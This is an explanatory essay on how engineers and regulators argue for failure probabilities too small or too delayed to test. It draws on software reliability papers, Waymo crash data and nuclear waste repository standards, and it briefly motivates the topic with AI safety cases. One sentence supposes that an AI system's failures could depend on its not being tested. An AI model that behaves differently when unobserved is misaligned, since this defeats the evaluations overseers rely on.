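# Making credible claims about failure probabilities that no test could ever observe

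## Why tests cannot establish a very small or long-delayed failure probability

Some systems need approval before anyone can learn by trial whether they fail. A nuclear waste repository has to keep radioactive material away from people for so long that some regulators require a safety argument covering as much as a million years. A company that injects carbon dioxide deep underground has to persuade a regulator that the gas will stay there long after the company is gone. In both fields, as in aviation, engineers have developed ways to argue that a failure is improbable when no test could show it, and regulators have developed ways to judge those arguments. Developers of advanced AI have begun to need similar methods, because the accidents that worry them most have not happened yet.

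Will a metal canister of spent nuclear fuel, buried several hundred metres underground, leak within 100,000 years? Will an AI system that people use a billion times a year ever cause a catastrophe? Most people would first think of running tests. Tests do provide some evidence, and we can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system goes through *n* trials without a failure. Suppose also that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in failure. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes such a run unlikely, so the run is evidence against a large *p*, and by the usual convention statisticians rule out every *p* that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest *p* that survives satisfies

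(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure probability after *n* independent trials with no failures. For example, after 300 operations without a given complication, the upper bound on its risk is still about 1 in 100. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

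The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so showing that a probability is very small takes a very large number of them. Suppose the developer of the AI system with a billion uses a year wants to show that it causes no more than one catastrophe a century. The probability per use must then be no higher than 1 in 100 billion. To support that figure by testing alone, the developer needs 300 billion clean trials, which is as many uses as the public would make in 300 years.

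The best-known target of this kind is civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for each separate way a system could fail and cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this number comes from dividing an overall goal of less than one accident in ten million hours among an assumed 100 such failure conditions. When a system runs continuously, hours take the place of trials, so a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand would need about 342 years.

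Such a strict target can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that at 10⁻⁹ per hour a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their figure implies roughly 100 million flight hours over the fleet's whole life. That is a thirtieth of the hours the tester needs, so the fleet would retire before its record could confirm the failure rate.

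### Ways round the arithmetic

In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA did the calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets it. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought the cost of such computers would rarely allow more than ten. Both papers are mostly about the ways engineers hoped to avoid such a wait.

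Extrapolating from earlier repairs does not avoid impractically long tests. Programmers find a bug, fix it and test again, and a statistical model (a reliability growth model) projects how the failure rate will keep falling with each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their fitted line reached the required level, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, after 23 repairs, but the twenty-third bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

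Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test log of a command and control system. They explained that the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so programmers fix them first, and each later repair lowers the failure rate by less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures could rule that out.

Redundancy looked more promising. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voting device takes the majority answer, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, the chance of a joint failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. An engineer could calculate that figure from failure rates that a test can measure. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the same measured rates at one execution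 a second are compatible with any hourly failure probability from zero to about 1 in 100.

The versions also do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

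Experiments of this kind can refute independence among mediocre programs, but excellent programs fail together too rarely for such experiments to confirm it. Suppose two versions each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If their failures were independent, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true joint rate were a thousand times higher, a tester could watch for a century and most likely see no joint failures.

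A developer's good record is only limited evidence that the next product will be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced an ultra-reliable product on each of *n* attempts. For an assessor who began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh product will not be ultra-reliable. Few methods have produced even one product that anyone has shown to be ultra-reliable.

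They also put the original problem in Bayesian terms, starting from an observer's prior belief and revising it in the light of evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a billion hours without failure give only even odds of a billion more. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less hold that belief before the test begins. The test adds next to nothing, so the justification for the belief has to come from elsewhere.

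Neither pair claimed that the limit on what testing can show is the same for every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would reach their target. This does not help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged their basic message still valid but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit for all software. By then, faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but it was uncertain whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers right or wrong could be trusted.

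The guidelines for certifying airliner software at the time set no numerical failure rate, on the ground that no available method gave trustworthy results, and called for good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate back-up systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration still exempts some equipment from numerical requirements. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), makers of certain emergency equipment for aircraft cabins need not show a failure probability, because nobody can quantify the likelihood of the many circumstances that lead to an evacuation. The agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

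Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect go further and reject probabilities for design faults, because they think using them invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They argue that anyone who prefers one set of engineering practices to another is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about frequency.

### A failure common enough to count

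The difficulty disappears when failures are frequent. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, the difference amounts to 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. Luck cannot explain the difference between Waymo's roughly 180 crashes and the more than 1,000 expected from human drivers.

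The comparison is open to dispute. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the third or so of injury crashes that are never reported to police, and it leaves out freeways. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that put the gap at 68% over about 50 million miles. But these are disputes about measurement, which more or better data can settle.

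Even this fleet has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so Waymo does not publish a separate one. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is probably below 1.1 per hundred million miles.

### Rare, late, or missing from the test

Waymo will eventually drive enough miles to make up for its shortage of data on deaths. Fatal crashes are rare, and more trials always help when a failure is rare, since doubling the miles halves the bound on the failure rate. A test can also show no failures because the failure takes too long to develop, or because the conditions that cause it never arise during the test. The record looks the same in all three cases, so it is easy to mistake the last two for a shortage of trials.

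Suppose we observe a thousand waste canisters for 30 years and none leaks. Those 30,000 canister-years show that a canister leaks less than once in 10,000 years only if it is as likely to leak in its first year as in its ten-thousandth, which is not true of corrosion. If groundwater takes 5,000 years to corrode through the metal, every canister will pass the 30-year test and leak later. Testing a million canisters would give the same result. Good and bad designs are both certain to pass, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

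Butler and Finelli remark in a footnote that if a program's failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to put the system into the state it would have reached at each moment and test it there. That is at least conceivable for a computer, but nobody can put a canister into the state it will be in after 50,000 years. Laboratories can speed up corrosion with heat or harsher water, but the conclusion depends on a theory that connects the fast process with the slow one, and testing more samples under the same harsh conditions does not show whether that theory is correct.

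Missing conditions are a more serious problem for a test, because more trials cannot reveal failures that occur only under those conditions. Suppose a system fails with probability *f* when a certain condition holds and never fails otherwise. If the condition holds in a share *w* of real use, the failure probability in service is *w* × *f*. But if the condition never occurs in the test, the expected number of test failures is zero, whatever the value of *f* and however many trials are run. No number of miles in Phoenix would show how a driverless car handles snow, and Waymo acknowledges that its comparison covers no cities with appreciable snowfall.

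The arithmetic of the rule of three is still correct in such a case, but its assumption that a trial has the same chance of failure as a real use is false. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of the inputs in service. They add that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

Tests cannot establish the canister's failure probability mainly because failure could come long after the tests end. They also leave out some conditions the canister may face, such as the weight of a future ice sheet. With the AI system, the problem is that failures are rare and can depend on conditions missing from the tests, such as a request that no tester thought of or the fact that the system is not being tested.

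### Two systems that have to last

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels, usually several hundred metres down in stable rock, for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. The waste is mostly spent reactor fuel, or the glass blocks left after reprocessing. Workers seal it in metal containers (copper in the Swedish design), pack clay around them in many designs, and eventually fill and close the tunnels. The main danger is water, which can corrode a container, dissolve some of the waste and carry it through cracks in the rock to a well or a river. Engineers therefore rely on several barriers, which are natural or built parts of the system that prevent or slow a release. The container keeps water off the waste, and the clay and the rock slow whatever gets out. The delay gives the radioactivity time to decay. After something like 100,000 years or more, spent fuel is about as toxic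 as the uranium ore it came from.

At a carbon dioxide storage site, the operator pumps compressed gas down a well into porous rock, often sandstone full of salty water, usually more than 800 metres below the surface. The pressure at that depth keeps the carbon dioxide dense, so the rock can hold far more of it. The carbon dioxide is still lighter than the water, so it rises until it meets a layer of tight rock, the caprock, and spreads sideways. Over centuries, some of it dissolves in the water and a little turns to solid mineral, which makes escape less likely. Carbon dioxide could get past the caprock, the main barrier, through a geological fault, a badly plugged old well, or cracks that the operator opens by injecting at too high a pressure. Unlike a repository, a storage site reacts quickly. The pressure changes and the gas spreads within months or years, so the operator can check part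 of the forecast during injection.

### The terms of the argument

The central calculation for a repository is the performance assessment, which covers how a disposal system will behave over its regulated lifetime, including what can happen, how likely it is and what follows. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A performance assessment usually supplies part of that evidence. The term "safety case" has spread well beyond nuclear waste. Waymo uses a safety framework and a safety case to judge whether a vehicle is ready for the road, then checks both against crash statistics afterwards. Some AI developers now write safety cases too.

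Every such argument has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty about which chance events will occur, such as whether a large earthquake will strike a site in the next 10,000 years. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or the true value of a fixed quantity, such as the rate at which a given metal corrodes in a given groundwater. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but whether the earthquake happens remains a matter of chance even if geologists know its probability well.

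A figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour describes chance events, but whether anyone should believe it is an epistemic question. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if they had to write their original paper again, the main change would probably be to emphasize this question more. They pair each claimed failure probability with a level of confidence, which is the probability that the true failure probability is no worse than the claimed one.

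## Deciding what must be shown, for how long and how surely

Before anyone can judge whether a repository is safe enough, a regulator has to define "safe enough". A standard does this by specifying which harm to measure, whom to protect, for how long, how probable a bad outcome may be, and how strong the proof must be. Scientists can inform these choices, but the choices are partly matters of policy, and regulators have made them differently.

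The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the standards for two American sites. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico takes waste from the nuclear weapons programme. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the site Congress chose for the country's spent reactor fuel. Sweden has a single standard for spent fuel and other nuclear waste. The table compares the three standards, with doses in millisieverts (mSv), which weight radiation by its effect on the body.

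| | WIPP | Yucca Mountain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm measured | Total radioactive release | Yearly dose | Yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm |
| Person protected | Nobody in particular | A local resident with high exposure | A representative member of the most exposed group |
| Period | 10,000 years | 1 million years | About 100,000 years, then up to 1 million as an illustration |
| Limit | Less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set amount, and less than 1 in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that amount | 0.15 mSv for 10,000 years, then 1 mSv | 1 in a million |
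| Degree of proof | Reasonable expectation | Reasonable expectation | A reasoned argument that reports risks and uncertainties |

### Releases, doses and risks

Most of the waste at WIPP is clothing, tools, rags and sludge contaminated with small amounts of plutonium. The waste lies 655 metres down in a layer of ancient salt, which creeps slowly and will eventually close around it, as EPA explained in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022). The main limit, set in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, applies to the total release over 10,000 years.

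To show that a repository meets this limit, assessors draw an exceedance curve, with the size of a release on the horizontal axis and the probability of a larger one on the vertical axis. Suppose an assessment finds a 90% chance of no release, a 6% chance of half the set amount, a 3.95% chance of three times the set amount and a 0.05% chance of twenty times the set amount. The chance of exceeding the set amount is then 4%, which is below the limit of 1 in 10. The chance of exceeding ten times the set amount is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the repository passes. If the chance of the largest release were 0.2%, the repository would fail, even though its chance of exceeding the set amount would rise only to 4.15%. The rule is deliberately stricter on large releases, requiring a release ten times bigger to be a hundred times less likely.

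One curve covers only aleatory uncertainty, such as whether someone will one day drill into the repository. It assumes one set of values for quantities nobody knows exactly, such as how easily plutonium dissolves in the local brine. Different values give a different curve. The criteria for WIPP, which J. J. Keller reprints, therefore require many curves, and the applicant must show their full range and demonstrate with 95% statistical confidence that their mean meets the limits. There must be enough curves to give at least a 95% chance that the highest one lies above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. With *n* independent curves that chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is the calculation behind the rule of three applied to model runs instead of machine trials, so the applicant needs at least 299 curves.

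The 95% covers only the error from running the model a limited number of times, so it is narrower than the confidence Littlewood and Strigini wanted attached to a failure probability. If the model leaves out an important process, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong curve.

With a limit on releases, nobody has to guess where people will live or what they will drink in 8,000 years. (WIPP must also meet separate requirements that protect individuals and groundwater.) A dose limit requires such guesses. For Yucca Mountain, EPA handled this by defining a hypothetical person, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", who lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley live today and draws water where the contamination is worst. The Department of Energy, which would build the repository, must let the geology, groundwater and climate change in its calculations but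 hold society, technology and human biology constant.

The Yucca Mountain dose limits apply to an expected dose, which is the yearly dose to this person averaged over possible futures, weighted by their probability. A 1 in 100 chance of receiving 10 mSv in a given year counts as 0.1 mSv, so the limits do not include a separate permitted probability.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) converts dose into risk at 7.3% per sievert (1,000 mSv). A yearly risk of one in a million corresponds to about 0.014 mSv a year, less than a tenth of the early limit at Yucca Mountain. However, Sweden accepts a risk ten times higher when only a few people are exposed, for example through a single drilled well. That corresponds to 0.14 mSv a year, almost the same as the American limit for the first 10,000 years. After that, the American limit is about seven times as high as the Swedish one for small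 groups.

Averaging over possible futures can also hide who bears a risk. Suppose an earthquake is certain to damage a repository once in the next 100,000 years, at a time nobody can predict, and for the following century it gives people nearby a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Any particular year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in that century, so the average risk is 1 in 10 million a year. That is a tenth of the permitted risk, so the repository passes, even though people living nearby during that century will bear a hundred times the permitted risk. The less assessors know about when the earthquake will happen, the lower the average risk they calculate for each year. In such cases the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority advises developers to also calculate the risk to people who live just after the event.

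### How a court lengthened the period

EPA's original standard for Yucca Mountain, issued in 2001, also stopped at 10,000 years. The Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the peak dose after that period, but no limit applied to it. A design whose containers all failed after 20,000 years could have passed, however high the resulting dose.

EPA had less freedom than it supposed, because a 1992 law required its standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy reported that it found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years or any other figure. It said the risk might peak tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, and that the geology at Yucca Mountain was stable enough to assess the risk for about a million years. The Academy therefore recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest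 risk within that period.

EPA kept to 10,000 years because it already used that period for other long-lived hazardous waste, many other countries used it for repositories, and the limit focused attention on the containers and tunnels, which designers can control. EPA also doubted that anyone could make meaningful projections of human exposure over hundreds of thousands of years. The Department of Energy agreed, and told EPA that a much longer period would be unprecedented and unworkable. Nevada, which opposed the repository, wanted the period to include the peak dose, and sued.

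In July 2004, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* because it was not consistent with the Academy's findings. The ruling rested on the wording of one law about one site, so it did not establish that science always requires a million years. The judges also did not find the dose limit too high. They said the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons. Both sides claimed some success. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* quotes the energy secretary as "pleased" that the choice of site had survived and Nevada's attorney general as saying the project was "stopped in its tracks".

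EPA responded with a period of exactly one million years, which it defended in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). The Academy had said only "on the order of" a million, and some commenters on the draft wanted as much as ten million. EPA preferred a definite end because otherwise the parties to a licence hearing could argue endlessly about whether the peak dose fell inside the period. It also pointed out that the nearest significant fault slips by about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million.

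### How much dose to allow in the far future

Extending the period reopened the question of the dose limit. In 2005, EPA proposed to keep the limit at 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and raise it to 3.5 mSv a year afterwards. The higher figure was the estimated difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado, so a future resident near the repository would receive no more in total than people in Colorado already do. Most people who commented on the limit opposed it, and many objected to using natural radiation as a measure of what is safe.

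The final rule cut the later limit to 1 mSv, about a third of what an average American receives each year from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends the same limit for members of the public. But the Commission's limit covers all man-made sources combined, except medical ones, and critics complained that EPA had given the whole allowance to one repository. EPA answered that the area had no other significant source.

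The Committee to Bridge the Gap estimated in *New Yucca Rule Would Allow Equivalent of 1700 Chest Xrays* (2008) that the rule would lead to one cancer for every 125 people exposed over a lifetime, far outside the range of risk that EPA normally accepts. EPA's figures are compatible with this. It estimated a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 5.75 in 100,000 at 1 mSv, or about 1 in 250 over 70 years, and the risk of any cancer would be higher because not every cancer is fatal. The disagreement was over whether people in the distant future are owed the same limit as people in the next 10,000 years. The Academy had called a single limit for all generations consistent with fairness, but it left the decision to "social judgment".

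EPA defended a looser limit mainly by citing uncertainty. Its staff built a simplified model of the site, adjusted it so that the mean dose at 10,000 years was exactly 0.15 mSv, and ran it on to the time of the peak dose. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentile doses grew about a hundredfold, even though the model allowed for no further container failures. This is good evidence that late doses are harder to predict, but weaker evidence for a higher limit, because the true dose could as easily be above the calculated one as below it.

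Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, made a better argument. Speaking for himself, he told the Senate that the length of the period and the choice of the protected person are closely connected. EPA's hypothetical resident always draws water from the worst spot, a more cautious assumption than the committee had preferred. Applying 0.15 mSv to that person for a million years could make the standard stricter than the committee had intended. Comparing dose limits alone can therefore mislead, because a standard that is lenient in one choice can be strict in another.

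### Mean or median

A performance assessment produces a range of doses for each year, which the regulator has to reduce to one number to compare with the limit. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, describe how analysts for the Department of Energy handled 392 uncertain quantities. Each set of possible values gave a different curve of expected dose over time, averaged over chance events such as earthquakes and eruptions. In 2005 EPA proposed using the mean of such curves for the first 10,000 years and the median after that.

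The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose nine runs of a model give the following doses for the same distant year, in mSv:

0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5, 15

With a limit of 1 mSv, the repository passes if judged by the median result, 0.2 mSv, but fails if judged by the mean, about 2 mSv. One of the nine runs, at 15 mSv, contributes most of that mean. If that run had given 150 mSv instead, the mean would rise to 17 mSv and the median would stay at 0.2 mSv.

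EPA argued that a few extreme runs should not decide the matter. They may come from very improbable combinations of values, or from pessimistic assumptions that modellers made to be cautious. In the second case, the mean partly reflects the modellers' caution rather than the site's danger. Critics replied that the median was too lax because it discounted the futures in which people receive high doses, and pointed out that the Academy had recommended the mean.

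The critics had the stronger case if the purpose is to limit risk. Regulators assume that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose. On that assumption, a person's overall chance of cancer, allowing for everything the assessors do not know, is proportional to the mean dose. The median does not reflect how bad the worst results are. If five runs out of nine gave no dose and the other four gave a lethal one, the median would be zero. EPA could better address its worry about exaggerated assumptions by correcting the assumptions.

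In 2008, EPA adopted the mean for the whole million years. It gave the simpler reason that the mean was straightforward and clearly consistent with the Academy's recommendation, as the law required.

### Reasonable expectation

The American rules require a "reasonable expectation" that a repository will meet its limits. Under the WIPP rule, a performance assessment need not provide complete assurance, because the long period and the nature of the events make substantial uncertainty inevitable. The Academy likewise wrote that no analysis of compliance could ever be absolute proof.

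A regulator who demanded proof would have to reject every site, and the waste would still have to be kept somewhere. In 2004, most American spent fuel was in temporary stores at reactors, and the country had more than 100 storage sites in 39 states. Such stores are safe only while somebody looks after them. A regulator who refuses a repository for lack of proof is choosing to rely on future governments to do this, and their behaviour is at least as hard to predict as the movement of groundwater.

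Under the "reasonable expectation" test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides on the licence for Yucca Mountain, still does not let an applicant leave out an important quantity merely because it is hard to measure. The analysis should cover the full range of defensible values, not only the extreme ones. A mean dose below the limit is not enough by itself, because the Commission must examine the data, the models and the treatment of uncertainty before it reaches a view. Nevada challenged the test in the same 2004 case, and the court let it stand.

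The phrase "reasonable expectation" does not set a numerical level of confidence. The 95% confidence required at WIPP applies only to the sampling of the curves, and neither American rule states how confident the regulator must be that the model is right. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same application and disagree about whether the expectation is reasonable.

### A limit or an indicator

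Many specialists think that a dose calculated for 500,000 years from now should not be subject to a strict limit. The Nuclear Energy Agency regards such calculations as illustrations of how a repository might behave, and holds that numerical criteria for the far future should serve as references instead of absolute legal limits. Geologists can set bounds on how the rock will change, but nobody can do so for where people will live or what they will eat. The link between dose and harm may also change, because it depends on medicine and on how common cancer from other causes is. The International Commission on Radiological Protection considers that nobody can forecast doses and risks, as measures of damage to health, with any certainty beyond several hundred years.

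Several countries have written this view into their rules. France applies a limit of 0.25 mSv a year for at least 10,000 years, then keeps that figure as a reference value. Finland limits doses for at least several thousand years and then limits releases, which avoids predicting how people will live. Sweden requires a detailed analysis of the first 1,000 years and a full risk calculation to about 100,000 years, long enough to include an ice age. Beyond that, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority considers a strict comparison with the one-in-a-million limit "not meaningful". Developers should discuss the calculated risk alongside other evidence, such as how well each barrier still works and how much radioactive material passes through it. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023), members of the authority's staff, confirm in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent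 nuclear fuel* that the first 100,000 years were the main compliance period in the review of the Forsmark repository, which the Swedish government approved in 2022.

EPA accepted most of the reasoning behind this approach but still set a fixed limit, because it saw its legal task as setting one that an applicant either meets or does not. It objected that a softer target "could be exceeded for unspecified reasons and by unspecified amounts". With a fixed number, the applicant also knows in advance what to show, and a regulator under political pressure has more difficulty excusing a bad result.

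The American and Swedish approaches differ in practice when a calculated dose is too high. Suppose an assessment puts the mean dose at 2 mSv a year after 300,000 years. The Department of Energy could not get a licence for Yucca Mountain on that result, and would have to improve the design or justify a different analysis. In Sweden, the developer would have to explain what causes the high figure and report what could reduce it, but the regulator could still approve the repository after weighing the other evidence. The Swedish approach therefore depends heavily on the regulator's judgement and independence. The American approach gives the applicant a reason to adjust uncertain inputs until the mean falls below the limit, so it depends on reviewers who can tell whether those inputs are justified.

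## Listing possible failures and giving probabilities to events nobody has seen

A dose limit applies only to the failures that assessors include in their calculation. If they overlook one, the calculated dose may be too low, and a stricter limit would not reveal the mistake. Assessors therefore start by listing everything that might affect the site, then decide what they can leave out and estimate how probable the remaining events are.

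Engineers call the items features, events and processes, or FEPs. A feature is an object, structure or condition, such as a waste container or a crack in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, is short compared with the regulated period. A process, such as corrosion, continues for all or much of that period.

### Compiling the list

For an assessment of Yucca Mountain in 2000, analysts at the Department of Energy (DOE) started from a draft Nuclear Energy Agency database of 1,261 items, mostly from other repository programmes. They added 292 items from earlier work on Yucca Mountain, 82 from workshops, 13 that specialists thought of while writing their reports, and 8 from Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014, *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*).

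Many of the resulting 1,656 items overlapped, so the analysts merged them into 328 broader ones. Further reviews had brought the number to 374 by the 2008 licence application. One item, magma breaking through the bulkheads between the tunnels, dropped out because engineers removed the bulkheads from the design. DOE kept 152 of the 374 items in its calculation and excluded the other 222.

### Three grounds for leaving an item out

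The American rules allow an applicant to exclude an item because it is too improbable, because it would make too little difference, or because a regulation rules it out. A massive meteorite strike is an example of the first. An eruption far from the repository can be excluded for the second reason, since leaving it out would not significantly change the size or timing of the dose in the first 10,000 years. The third covers social and institutional developments, because the regulations tell applicants to assume that society stays the same.

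Excluding a failure for low consequence can also rely on its low probability. In the *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its licence application, DOE acknowledged that some items seemed extremely improbable but that nobody could calculate a probability well enough to exclude them on that ground. It excluded them for low consequence instead, after a qualitative evaluation that took into account that they were not expected to happen. This is reasonable when the harm would be small anyway, but when the harm would be large, the exclusion depends on the probability that nobody could calculate.

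DOE also excluded "inadequate quality control and deviations from design", arguing that management controls would keep the work within the conditions it had analysed. But it included containers that fail early because of a manufacturing or handling defect. The exclusion therefore covers broader failures, such as workers building a repository that differs from the one in the calculation, and relies on the controls working.

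Whether an event's consequence is low enough to exclude depends on the rest of the dose. If an earthquake adds 0.001 mSv to a calculated dose of 1 mSv, leaving it out barely changes the total. But if better containers later cut the rest of the dose to 0.002 mSv, the same earthquake accounts for a third of the total. Rechard and colleagues point out that analysts should therefore expect to bring back some items they once excluded.

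One of the hardest items to exclude was criticality, a nuclear chain reaction in the buried waste. In 1994, two scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory claimed that plutonium collecting in the rock could explode. Others at the laboratory replied that the geology made such a concentration very unlikely and that any energy release would be far smaller. DOE eventually considered four possible triggers and four places where a chain reaction might start. It found a combined probability below 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The largest part of that probability came from workers loading a container wrongly, with too little neutron-absorbing material or with fuel that was still too reactive, so the estimate depended mainly on the workers' error rate.

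### What the cut-off adds up to

An item is too improbable to include if its chance of happening is below one in 100 million a year. For an event with a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it happens at least once in *t* years is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

With λ at the cut-off of 10⁻⁸, this gives 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years and about 1 in 100 over a million years.

The cut-off applies to each item separately and doesn't limit their total probability, so many small risks can add up. If twenty independent events are each just below the cut-off, there is an 18% chance that at least one will occur in a million years. For a hundred such events, the chance is 63%. The total for Yucca Mountain is surely much lower than its 222 exclusions might suggest, because DOE excluded many of them on other grounds and some of the rest are far below the cut-off.

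How much the total matters depends on how much harm each event would do. Suppose an event at the cut-off would permanently raise the dose. It has a 1% chance of happening within a million years, so by the end of that period it adds 1% of its dose to the expected dose. It would have to give people 100 mSv a year to use up the whole limit of 1 mSv a year, but twenty such events would need to give only 5 mSv a year each. The cut-off therefore protects well against overlooking one severe event, but less well against overlooking many moderate ones.

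An applicant could also exploit the cut-off by dividing one event into several. If dikes of magma reach a repository at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, half from the west and half from the south, each half falls below the cut-off. The NRC guards against this by grouping all events that a common natural process can cause, such as all credible earthquakes, into a single event class. DOE's criticality analysis followed the same principle when it added up the probabilities for different triggers and places.

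After the court's ruling, EPA extended the period of the dose limit from 10,000 years to a million, which created another gap. For the years after 10,000, DOE had to consider earthquakes, magma, climate change and general corrosion, along with everything it had already included for the earlier period. Other items that it had excluded for the first 10,000 years stayed excluded for the whole million, so the calculation could still omit a slow process that becomes important only after 50,000 years.

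### Whether a list can be complete

DOE tested its list by building a second one independently. Analysts started from the functions a repository must perform, divided each into smaller functions, and compared the result with the main list. When the Nuclear Energy Agency updated its database in 2006, DOE checked the additions and found that its own list already covered them. Three further rounds of review mostly turned up items already on the list.

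Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic works for lists of possible failures. Suppose one team lists 300 failures, another lists 200, and 190 appear on both lists. The first team found 95% of what the second team found, so its 300 are probably about 95% of all possible failures, which makes the total about 316. Together the teams listed 310, leaving about 6 that neither found.

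This estimate assumes that the teams' omissions are independent. Specialists who trained in the same field and read the same reports are likely to miss the same things, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The true number of missing items would then be higher than 6, and the overlap would not show how much higher. DOE's comparison with the international database is weaker still, because DOE developed its list from that database. Repeated searches that find little make a large gap less likely, but they cannot prove a list is complete.

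Outsiders can add an item that the specialists would not have taken seriously. In 1988 a DOE geologist, Jerry Szymanski, argued from veins of calcite in trenches near the site that earthquakes had repeatedly pumped groundwater hundreds of metres up into the mountain. If he was right, water could flood the repository. A 17-member panel of the National Academy of Sciences unanimously rejected the idea in 1992, and worst-case modelling gave a rise of less than 20 metres. Nevada went on funding research into it. The question was settled in 2001, 13 years after Szymanski raised it, when two groups of scientists reported that some of the minerals had formed from hot fluids, but about 5 million years ago. The minerals were also only on the floors of cavities, whereas flooding would have coated every surface.

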